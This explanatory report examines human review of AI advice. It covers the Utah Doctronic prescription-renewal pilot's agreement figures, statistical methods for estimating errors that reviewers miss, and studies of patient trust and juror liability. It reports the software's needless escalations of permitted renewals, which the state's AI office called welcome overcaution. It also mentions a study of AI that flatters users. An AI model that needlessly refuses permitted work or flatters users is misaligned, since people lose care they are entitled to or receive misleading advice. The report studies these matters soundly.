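| – The doctor agreed that it should | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| – The doctor called it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

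The state can therefore report that a first or second doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

The same figures give a rough estimate of what would have happened if a second doctor had checked every recommended renewal. In about six of every 100, the first doctor hesitated and the second approved. If both were equally strict, the second doctors would also have hesitated over about six that the first had approved. Both doctors would then have approved 85 per cent of the renewals, both would have hesitated over 3 per cent, and they would have disagreed on 12 per cent. The same software and doctors could therefore be reported as having 97 per cent of renewals approved by at least one doctor or 85 per cent approved by both.

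This estimate assumes that the second doctors judged each case afresh. It implies that two doctors would agree with each other in 88 per cent of cases, while a doctor agreed with the software in 91 per cent. These figures fit a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other.

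The choice of figure could determine whether a pilot passes. Doctronic would miss the thresholds in all the later pilots at 91 per cent, but at 97 per cent it would pass the 95 per cent threshold and miss Legion's. An agreement that sets a threshold therefore needs to specify whether the first doctor's answer counts. Otherwise, the company may keep asking for second opinions until it passes.

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study with a similar weakness. The study compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The leading diagnoses matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plans in 99.2 per cent. Experts then reviewed the cases with different diagnoses and judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1 per cent of them, or about 34 of 95. This review was a useful check on the disagreements, but it could not show how often the AI and the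 clinician had made the same wrong diagnosis in the other 405 cases.

### What the Utah doctors were agreeing with

TechTarget reports that the doctors who did not agree at first mostly wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that a renewal was safe. Most were not correcting a wrong dose or drug. Doctors based their approvals on the information the software had gathered, so a renewal could still count as an agreement if another doctor had stopped the drug the week before and the software had no record of it.

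The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's electronic health record from a traditional in-person provider. It also compares the software with ordinary doctors, who often renew prescriptions without a full record. That comparison is fair when deciding whether to allow the software, but the missing information can still cause harm. The presentation to the board lists improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

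The needless escalations are easier to see, and the company has an incentive to reduce them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The AI office, however, wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution, which it called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

Tuning the software to escalate less readily would affect both kinds of mistake. It might spare doctors some of the 87 needless referrals in the table, but it might also add to the 65 cases in which the software recommended renewal and a first doctor thought more information was needed. The software should perhaps have escalated some of those 65. A state that tracked only needless referrals would see the change as an improvement with no drawbacks.

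### What zero serious errors can prove

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated all the disagreements between its doctors and its software as "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the software misbehave, an exercise called red teaming, found potential vulnerabilities, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

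Finding no serious errors early on is good news, but its value depends on the number of cases reviewed. Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as implausible if it would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^250 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.012, so the result is still compatible with serious errors in up to about 1.2 per cent of renewals.

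A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n cases without an error, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Cases in a row without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
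| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or zero. But a state needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 renewals, and the first phase alone will not supply that many for any single group of medicines.

The rule also holds only if the reviewers would have recognised every serious error. If they catch only 60 per cent, 250 reviews count as about 150 perfect ones, and the limit rises from 1.2 to 2 per cent. Reports of harm can miss errors too. Doctronic must tell the state about any bad health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke may never mention it to the company, and her hospital may not connect it with a renewal three months earlier.

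The 250 cases tested one version of the software, so they are weaker evidence about a new version if the company later tunes it to approve more. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warning that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without the scrutiny it received at first. A regulator could address this by restarting the count after any change that affects which cases the software approves.

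### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The original agreement ran for 12 months, until October 2026. The AI office says that extending it requires a decision and is not automatic. Tanner's report in November described doctors still approving every prescription renewal, so the pilot had apparently continued and was still in its first phase. By then the state had removed two medicines from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

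Doctronic's own physicians produced the May figures. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI office had started an independent review, and the presentation to the board included a promise that a third party would validate the reported data. Stevens reported that on 5 October the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots. Officials say that for the treatment pilots, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine decision logs with patients' identities removed and stress-test the software's safeguards. An outside doctor would learn most by judging a random sample of approved renewals, because the first five months of data contain no second opinion on those.

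The state will soon have many more such figures to interpret. It has asked the licensing board, which had earlier called for the pilot's suspension, to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Nolla Health, a company already in the programme, says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its treatment recommendations. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor approves Nolla's acne prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. Even if none of those patients suffered a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. Nolla's software prescribes only topical treatments, such as creams, for acne that isn't severe, so a mistake will usually matter less than one involving a blood thinner.

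### Drafts that doctors used and drafts they threw away

Hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, which a clinician can send, edit or ignore. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, published in September 2025, looked for errors in 1,570 of these drafts. Clinicians had used 132 of them, about 8 per cent. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the discarded ones, so the clinicians' choices were informative about the quality of the drafts.

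A language model counted the errors using a list of 59 error types, and it could compare each draft with clinicians' past replies to similar messages. On 100 messages that people also checked, its labels matched theirs only about half the time, so the averages are rough. The comparison between used and discarded drafts is more reliable if the model was equally inaccurate about both. However, a model that counts errors may overlook the same omissions as the model that wrote the drafts.

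A hospital cannot reliably tell which drafts contained errors from a log of which ones clinicians used. The 132 used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, or about 36 in total, although clinicians may have fixed some before sending the replies. If the discarded drafts averaged 0.69 errors each, at most 69 per cent of them contained an error, so at least 445 of the 1,438 had none that the model could find. Clinicians may have ignored those because they preferred to write their own reply, had already phoned the patient or never opened the draft.

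Subtle omissions, such as failing to tell a patient that she needed urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts than in the other group. For example, a patient might write that her indigestion gets worse when she climbs stairs. This can be a sign of heart disease, so the draft should tell her to seek help at once. If it only explains antacids, and does so accurately, a clinician who checks each sentence will find nothing to correct.

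Review changes the mix of errors as well as their number. In an invented example, prescription-renewal software makes 100 errors, of which 60 are wrong doses and 40 are failures to ask an important question. The doctor catches 80 per cent of the wrong doses, since she can compare them with the label, but only 25 per cent of the missing questions. This leaves 12 wrong doses and 30 missing questions.

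| | Made by the software | Corrected by the doctor | Reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Missing questions | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 42 |

Wrong doses make up 83 per cent of the corrections in the log, but only 29 per cent of the errors that reach patients. Developers who set their priorities by the log would work first on doses, which the doctor already checks well, and most of the remaining harm would come from questions that rarely appear in the log.

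### Why reviewers change advice

Reviewers change AI advice for many reasons, only some of which are AI errors. The table sorts the common reasons, with invented examples from a reply to a patient who asks about her blood-pressure tablets.

| Reason for the change | Example | Did the AI make an error? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The draft gives the wrong maximum dose | Yes | Better software or a better source |
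| Omission | The draft does not ask about swollen ankles | Yes, if the answer could change the advice | A required question |
| Missing context | The doctor knows that the patient became pregnant last month | Not on the facts it had | A more complete record |
| Local practice | The clinic checks blood pressure after two weeks, and the draft says four | Usually not | The clinic's own protocol |
| Tone | The draft sounds alarming | Sometimes, if it would frighten or mislead her | Examples of good replies |
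| Reviewer's preference | The doctor likes shorter sentences | No | Nothing, or a personal setting |

Only the first two rows clearly count as errors, so a clinic that reports all six as an error rate will make its software look worse than it is. In one study, ophthalmologists edited AI answers to 144 questions, and most of their changes adapted the answers to local practice, so another hospital might have used the same answers unedited. The reviewing doctors in Google's study of guardrailed AMIE also shortened many notes without necessarily finding anything wrong with them.

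The categories overlap, and a reviewer may not know which one applies. A doctor who adds "come in for a blood test" might be fixing a dangerous omission, following her clinic's routine or protecting herself from a complaint. Her reason matters because it determines the remedy. If developers treat one clinic's routine as a medical fact and train the software on it, they may make its advice worse for other clinics. A second clinician could sort a sample of edits by asking whether the original advice would have harmed the patient or changed their care.

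Researchers have also tried to estimate how much clinicians would edit a draft before anyone sends it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, published in January 2026, compares language models' drafts with clinicians' own replies, both in wording and in what each part of the reply does. The models had particular trouble asking patients for more information, which is also what Utah's reviewing doctors most often found lacking. The researchers conclude that developers need to adapt models to individual clinicians.

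This could save a lot of typing, and a clinic could use the predictions to send doubtful drafts to a doctor first. But a system trained to avoid edits learns what reviewers tend to change. If they rarely notice a missing question, training won't teach the system to add one. The system could lower the edit rate by matching each doctor's style without correcting for what she overlooks, and the log would still appear to show steady progress.

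### Decades of ignored alerts

Hospital prescribing software began warning doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses long before language models were in use. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues tested whether doctors overrode alerts because they were careless or because the alerts were useless. Doctors had overridden 52.6 per cent of about 157,000 alerts. Reviewers examined a selection of these overrides and considered 53 per cent appropriate on average, but the share varied widely by type of alert. It was 92 per cent for allergy warnings and only 12 per cent for recommendations about patients with poor kidney function.

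Doctors overrode these two types of alert about equally often, 77 and 78 per cent of the time, so a hospital would have had to review patients' cases, not just the override rate, to learn which type they were right to ignore. Removing both types to reduce interruptions would have lost warnings that patients needed, while ordering doctors to obey both would have denied some patients drugs they could safely take. Judging newer AI advice also requires reviewing cases, whether the logged override rate is high or, as in Utah, low.

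### Estimating the errors nobody caught

An organisation can estimate, but not count, the errors that nobody has noticed. The three main methods each require information that an ordinary log doesn't contain.

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, as Neely proposes. Suppose a clinic adds 30 invented renewals with known errors to a doctor's queue, and she catches 18, or 60 per cent. In the same period she corrects 24 genuine errors. If she catches genuine errors at the same rate, the software made 40 errors (24/0.6) and she missed 16.

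Thirty planted errors give only a rough catch rate. Catching 18 of them is consistent with a true rate of about 42 to 75 per cent, which would put the total number of errors between 32 and 57. The clinic must also leave out of the 24 any correction that changed good advice.

The bigger risk is that planted errors are easier to spot than genuine ones. It is easy to write a renewal with double the right dose, but harder to invent a plausible interview in which the software fails to ask the question that mattered. In the earlier example, the doctor caught 80 per cent of wrong doses and 25 per cent of missing questions. If the clinic planted only wrong doses, it would apply the 80 per cent rate to all 58 corrections and estimate about 14 missed errors, when the true number was 42. Planting each type of error separately would largely solve this, if the clinic knows which types exist.

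Random double review can estimate how many errors doctors miss without planting invented ones. Suppose doctors have approved 950 renewals without changes. Another doctor judges 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the first decision, and finds three clear errors. At that rate, the 950 renewals would contain about 28 missed errors, but three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, or between 6 and 81 missed errors. The second doctor may also miss errors. If she catches only 60 per cent of those in her sample, the best estimate rises from 28 to about 48.

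Radiologists have long kept comparable records about human readings, and these suggest that reviewers disagree much more often when they can't see the first answer. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also scores the colleague's report on the older scan. Participants typically disagree with only a few per cent of these reports. Abujudeh and colleagues (2010), in *Abdominal and Pelvic CT*, asked three experienced radiologists to reread scans without seeing the original reports. Their readings differed in major ways from colleagues' reports in 26 per cent of cases, and from their own earlier reports in 32 per cent.

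Hiding the report probably explains only part of the gap. Abdominal scans are complicated, the two sources defined disagreement differently, and a radiologist may be reluctant to mark down a colleague. Still, a hospital that lets the second reader see an AI report and the first doctor's approval should expect to find fewer errors than one that hides both.

The third method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If few do, the first catch must have missed many fish. For AI advice, two reviewers check the same cases separately, and an organisation counts the errors that both found.

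Suppose Dr Adams finds 40 errors and Dr Brown finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Adams found 20 of Brown's 30 errors, which suggests that she catches about two-thirds. If her 40 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general:

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

If one doctor finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the doctors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so they both missed about 10.

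The calculation assumes that one doctor is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to see than others. Suppose the software made another 40 errors because it failed to retrieve hospital letters, and neither doctor can detect these from the screen. Adams still finds 40 errors and Brown 30, including 20 found by both. The estimate remains 60, but the true total is 100. The doctors have missed 50 errors, five times the formula's estimate of 10.

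Milder versions of this problem also make the estimate too low. If both doctors easily notice wrong doses and usually overlook missing questions, they will find many of the same errors and look more thorough than they are. The estimate can also be too high if Adams concentrates on doses and Brown on interactions, because they will find few of the same errors even when together they have found nearly all of them. An organisation should therefore treat a low estimate from two similar reviewers as a minimum and, if it has enough cases, calculate a separate estimate for each type of error.

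Tax authorities face the same difficulty with human auditors. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns to estimate unpaid tax, but its auditors don't find all the undeclared income. To correct for this, the IRS uses detection controlled estimation, which compares what different auditors find on similar returns. If one auditor regularly finds more than her colleagues, the IRS infers that they missed some and adjusts its estimate upwards. A clinic with many reviewers could do the same with its renewals. But the method has the same difficulty with income that no auditor detects, such as cash that leaves no trace, as the two doctors have with the unretrieved hospital letters.

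In law, the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. Many of the filings came from people who represented themselves, with no professional to check the AI's work. The entries that involve lawyers are mostly failed reviews. They can't be used to work out what share of invented cases lawyers catch, because nobody counts the ones that lawyers removed before filing, or the ones that the judge and the opposing lawyer also missed. The number of entries could grow because lawyers check less, because more lawyers and litigants use AI, or because judges have learned what to look for.

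To find errors that similar reviewers share, an organisation needs information that those reviewers lacked. A clinic could phone 100 randomly chosen patients two weeks after an approved renewal and ask what they are taking, whether another doctor has changed anything and how they feel. A pharmacist could compare the same 100 approvals with the dispensing history. These checks would cost more per case than having another doctor glance at the screen, but they could reveal that a patient or another doctor had recently stopped a drug.

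## How verification affects the trust of clients and juries

A prescription marked "checked by a doctor" gives the patient no estimate of how many errors doctors miss. According to the safeguard argument, she can still rely on the advice because a professional has verified it. Whether she does rely on it is a separate question from whether she should.

### Trust without trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. A patient trusts a renewal if she is willing to rely on it, knowing that it could be wrong. The service behind it is trustworthy if it is competent at renewals and the people who run it are willing to do the work properly. Her trust is justified if she has good evidence for it, and well-grounded if the service is in fact trustworthy.

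Suppose two clinics use the same software to renew prescriptions, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 renewals, and both print "checked by a doctor" on the bottle. At the first clinic, the doctor compares each renewal with the patient's chart and corrects 40 of the errors. At the second, the doctor clicks through the queue and corrects five. If neither doctor adds errors, ten wrong renewals reach patients at the first clinic and 45 at the second. Patients at both clinics see the same label, so it can raise trust at the second clinic even though the doctor's check there makes the renewals only slightly more reliable.

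*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a stricter test for trust in AI models that can also be applied to human reviewers. Trust is warranted only if it would change when trustworthiness changes. If the second doctor started reading the charts, her patients would see the same label and trust it no more than before. By this test, even patients' trust at the first clinic is unwarranted if it rests only on the label, although those patients will rarely be harmed.

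Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 American patients to choose between pairs of information labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. A line about a health care provider's oversight made patients 15.5 percentage points more likely to say they would trust a device. This was nearly as large as the effect of showing high instead of low accuracy (16.6 points), although the patients had no figures for how well the provider checked. Among those aged 55 and over, the oversight line increased stated willingness to use the device by 30 points, compared with 21 for higher accuracy.

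Companies have a reason to advertise human review, whatever its quality. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing" to name the use of phrases like "human in the loop" to present AI systems in the best possible light.

### The same advice under different labels

A mention of human review does not always increase trust, however. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 1,050 people four online exchanges in which someone asks a medical question and receives an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but one group believed a doctor had written them, another an AI chatbot, and a third a doctor and AI together.

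People rated the answers as more reliable under the doctor's label than under the AI label (d = 0.28) or the combined label (d = 0.29). Ratings under the combined label were no higher than under the AI label. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. At 0.28, a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the AI group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference.

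A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI was involved, with or without a doctor (d of at least 0.31). But when offered a link to the service, 19.3 per cent of the doctor group saved it, compared with 18.5 per cent of the AI group and 22.9 per cent of the combined group, differences that could easily be due to chance. Saving a link to an invented website is a much smaller step than taking medication, but it was the only action the researchers measured.

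ChatGPT had drafted the answers, and a physician had edited them and checked their accuracy. Only the combined label was therefore true, but people trusted the advice less under it than under the false claim that a doctor had written it alone. A clinic that discloses its use of AI may be trusted less than a competitor that doesn't.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, but the two groups of participants made different comparisons. Zhu's patients saw many AI devices, only some with a line about oversight, so oversight looked like an advantage. Each of Reis's participants saw only one label and may have compared it with an ordinary doctor.

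The wording of a label also affects trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments in online comments. They trusted arguments clearly more under a label that put the human first, with AI in support, than under an AI label, but hardly more under "AI with human assistance". Only 67 per cent of the people who saw "AI with human assistance" correctly identified what it meant, compared with 86 to 88 per cent for the other labels. Clients who read "AI-generated, professionally reviewed" could be just as unsure what the AI and the professional each did.

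Naming the reviewer's profession doesn't necessarily increase trust. Participants in *Ties of Trust* (2025) rated an AI tool for analysing political speeches as more accurate if humans were involved. But one group's ratings did not rise when they learned that the people checking it were data journalists, and one participant objected that people cannot judge such speeches objectively.

In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial advice with the same facts and recommendations, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. Some participants saw true labels, some false ones and some none. Falsely labelling the AI-style advice as expert advice raised its ratings for overall quality and fit with the person's situation (d = 0.47 for each, compared with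 no label). Labelling it correctly also raised its rating for fit (d = 0.40), so part of the gain may have come from having any label at all.

Participants distinguished between the writing styles most clearly when the advice carried an AI label. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label may encourage scrutiny, while an expert label encourages deference. If a reviewer's name has the same effect as an expert label, clients will look least carefully at advice they believe somebody has already checked. This evidence is tentative because the analysis was descriptive, participants only rated the advice, and no label described AI advice that an expert had checked.

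Style also affected trust when the advice was unlabelled. Advice in the planner's style scored better than the AI-style version on eight of ten measures, although the recommendations were identical. A company could therefore increase trust in its AI advice just by changing the tone.

Lay people may prefer legal advice from AI to advice from lawyers. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) describes experiments in which people rated how willing they were to act on answers from ChatGPT and from British lawyers. TechRound reports that they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice when they did not know the source. In a survey of 142 people, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that AI-written text labeled as human had the highest average trust score, 3.92. AI-written text labeled as AI scored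 3.78, higher than human-written text labeled as human, which scored 3.67.

Greater trust in advice does not show that the advice was better. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults to judge health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the nurse's advice the most credible, but agreement with common sense mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. Advice that contradicted common sense lost credibility even though it was accurate. Patients may likewise doubt a doctor who replaces the software's answer with a less obvious one.

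Patients also care how a doctor uses AI. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, this gap disappeared when the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's output. Neither experiment found a significant difference in willingness to follow the advice.

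Participants reasonably worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. But in the heart-sound study, deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion did not protect reviewers from a failing AI. A clinic could have its doctors decide first, tell its patients and win back their trust without catching any more errors.

### How mock jurors judge a missed error

Jurors consider a professional's review after something has gone wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one of two invented cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nonalgorithmic reports that 652 adults judged this case. Only the information about AI differed between versions of the case.

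| What participants read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with a figure for how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

If the five groups were equal in size, with about 130 people each, the confidence interval for the increase from 56.3 to 72.9 per cent would be roughly 5 to 28 points. The difference between 56.3 and 48.8 per cent could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that an unreliable AI leaves a radiologist better off than no AI.

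Jurors have some reason to judge a radiologist more harshly if the AI correctly flagged a bleed she missed. Suppose five in 100 similar scans show a bleed and half of the AI's flags are right. A flag then raises the chance of a bleed from 5 to 50 per cent, so she should look again. But the flag doesn't prove that the bleed was easy to see or that she looked carelessly. Bernstein suspects that many people imagine AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rate corrects this impression.

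The error rate made less difference in the other case, in which a patient died after a radiologist missed an abnormality in the patient's chest. The share of participants who sided against the radiologist fell only from 78.7 to 73.1 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. The researchers suggest that participants may have judged the severity of the two cases differently. A defence lawyer therefore can't count on evidence of the AI's false alarms to persuade a jury.

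Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which Bernstein and colleagues varied when the radiologist read the scan. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case with a correct AI flag. Nearly 75 per cent decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan once, after the flag. That fell to 53 per cent if he had also read it before the flag, although he missed the bleed on both readings and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

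These jurors, like Schaffernak's participants, gave the doctor credit for an independent look. A hospital might therefore introduce a second reading for legal protection, whether or not it finds more bleeds. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices have to weigh the time the extra reading takes against the lower liability when a radiologist misses something.

The preference for agreeing with AI extends beyond scans. In 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reported that American adults in a survey of 2,000 judged doctors less liable when they accepted AI advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on physicians as independent experts, so the physicians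 in the study resemble the people whose opinions often decide malpractice cases there.

Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. They then rated how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Grouping the results by dose shows how much the AI's agreement affected these ratings.

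| Who judged | Standard dose: AI agreed | Standard dose: AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose: AI agreed | Nonstandard dose: AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

American adults rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor chose. The German groups' ratings differed in the same direction, though two of the four differences could be due to chance. The doctor gave the same treatment in each pair of cases, so the AI's opinion changed how reasonable the decision seemed.

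### Why a reviewer might defer

Suppose a radiologist looks carefully at 100 scans the AI has flagged and believes each has a 2 per cent chance of showing a bleed. If she clears them all and her estimate is right, she misses two bleeds. If both patients sue and jurors react as they did in the first experiment, she can expect to lose one or two cases. If she accepts every flag, nobody can sue her for a missed bleed, but 98 patients face follow-up tests they don't need.

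Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's account that radiologists feel pressure to agree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". The resulting extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise health care costs for everyone.

Radiologists have much less legal reason to accept an AI's all-clear than to accept its alarm. About half of the mock jurors still sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed, and the small difference from the version without AI could be due to chance. The radiology experiments therefore suggest more pressure to accept alarms than to agree with the AI on everything, and accepting alarms could produce many false positives. The chemotherapy experiment suggests that agreeing with the AI has a broader advantage.

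Patients may add to the pressure on doctors to agree with AI. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had more confidence in a doctor's recommendation when an AI chatbot agreed with it. When the chatbot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and were more likely to think the doctor lazy. These effects appeared only when participants perceived the doctor as more human-like. A doctor who avoids disagreeing with AI to protect her reputation may leave its wrong advice uncorrected.

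These experiments don't show how often real doctors give in to the pressure, because they measured the reactions of jurors and patients. Mock jurors also have an easier task because they read a short summary, whereas real jurors hear lawyers question opposing experts and then deliberate. A good expert witness might persuade real jurors that a bleed was nearly invisible, or that any competent radiologist would have seen it.

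Most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them. But lawyers settle partly based on how they predict a jury would decide, and doctors may practise defensively because of the verdicts they imagine. The percentages are a rough guide to real verdicts, but the direction of the effect still matters in practice.

### What clients would need to know

A patient's trust is warranted only if it depends on evidence about the review. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that systems of accountability should help the public place and refuse trust intelligently. She thinks many fail because their reports are too complicated for non-experts to use. She finds it striking that polls generally showed public trust declining during the same decades that institutions added more accountability.

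A patient could judge a checked renewal much better with four pieces of information. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Answer on the renewal notice | How the patient can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked it? | Dr Clark, a licensed physician who works for the software company | She can confirm the licence and take the employer's interest into account. |
| What did she check? | Your answers and your pharmacy record, but not your hospital letters | She can mention a change that the hospital made last week. |
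| How often do reviewers disagree with the AI? | They change 4 in 100 of its proposals | She can see that doctors sometimes reject the software's advice. |
| How many errors slip through? | Outside doctors rechecked 500 approved renewals and found 5 mistakes | She can estimate the risk of relying on an approval. |

The rate at which reviewers disagree with an AI means little without the number of errors they miss. Suppose doctors at two clinics each correct 40 errors in 1,000 prescription renewals proposed by AI. Both clinics could truthfully advertise that their doctors change 4 per cent of the AI's proposals. But if the software made 50 errors at one clinic and 200 at the other, patients at the first receive ten wrong renewals and those at the second receive 160.

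The number of missed errors is the most useful figure and the hardest to obtain. Five mistakes in 500 cases suggests a rate of 10 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 23. The patient also needs to know the error rate at ordinary doctors' offices. If they get 15 in 1,000 renewals wrong, 10 is reassuring. Without that comparison, she might stop taking a drug she needs because of a risk she would face anywhere.

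Participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* valued details about the AI's accuracy and limitations, and wanted explanations of risks such as false positives. Some expected their clinicians to talk them through the label. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about clinical trial documents, patients wanted human review and disclosure of AI use. They trusted documents most when people had produced them without AI.

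Current rules would mostly give such information to institutions. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would require hospitals to record in writing which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. They would also have to say who is told about failures and who answers legal claims. Nonalgorithmic lists six such questions, none about how many errors reviewers miss. From 28 December 2026, federal rules will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, but Utah's draft would make hospitals obtain that information before they use a tool.

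### Too much information, or too much comfort

A patient collecting a prescription might not want to read a notice with all four answers. The labels that Zhu and colleagues tested were short, and 78 per cent of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, yet participants called a label too mentally demanding in about 27 per cent of ratings. Higher accuracy increased trust by 22 points among patients with high health literacy but only 11 points among those with low literacy. A service's statistics may therefore be least useful to patients with low health literacy, who most need help judging the service.

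If a clinic shortens the notice to "checked by a doctor", the notice may still reassure patients, but it no longer gives them the evidence. O'Neill similarly criticizes school league tables, which parents can easily read but which treat exam marks in different subjects as equivalent. A better short notice would keep the two facts that patients can use most easily: "About 10 in 1,000 approved renewals contain a mistake. We have not seen your hospital letters, so tell us if anyone has changed your medicines." The clinic could put the rest on a second page, and a pharmacist could explain it to anyone who asks.

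Even a clear notice may change people's opinions of an AI system more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on an AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Among 2,610 people, the stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the system (d between 0.11 and 0.18) but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A basic notice that the system was AI had no detectable effect even on their opinions of it.

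A clinic should therefore test its notice by observing what patients do. It could show volunteers notices from two imaginary services, one that missed 10 errors in 1,000 renewals and one that missed 100, and offer each volunteer a free call with a doctor. If the same number asked for the call under both notices, the figures would not be helping them decide whom to trust.

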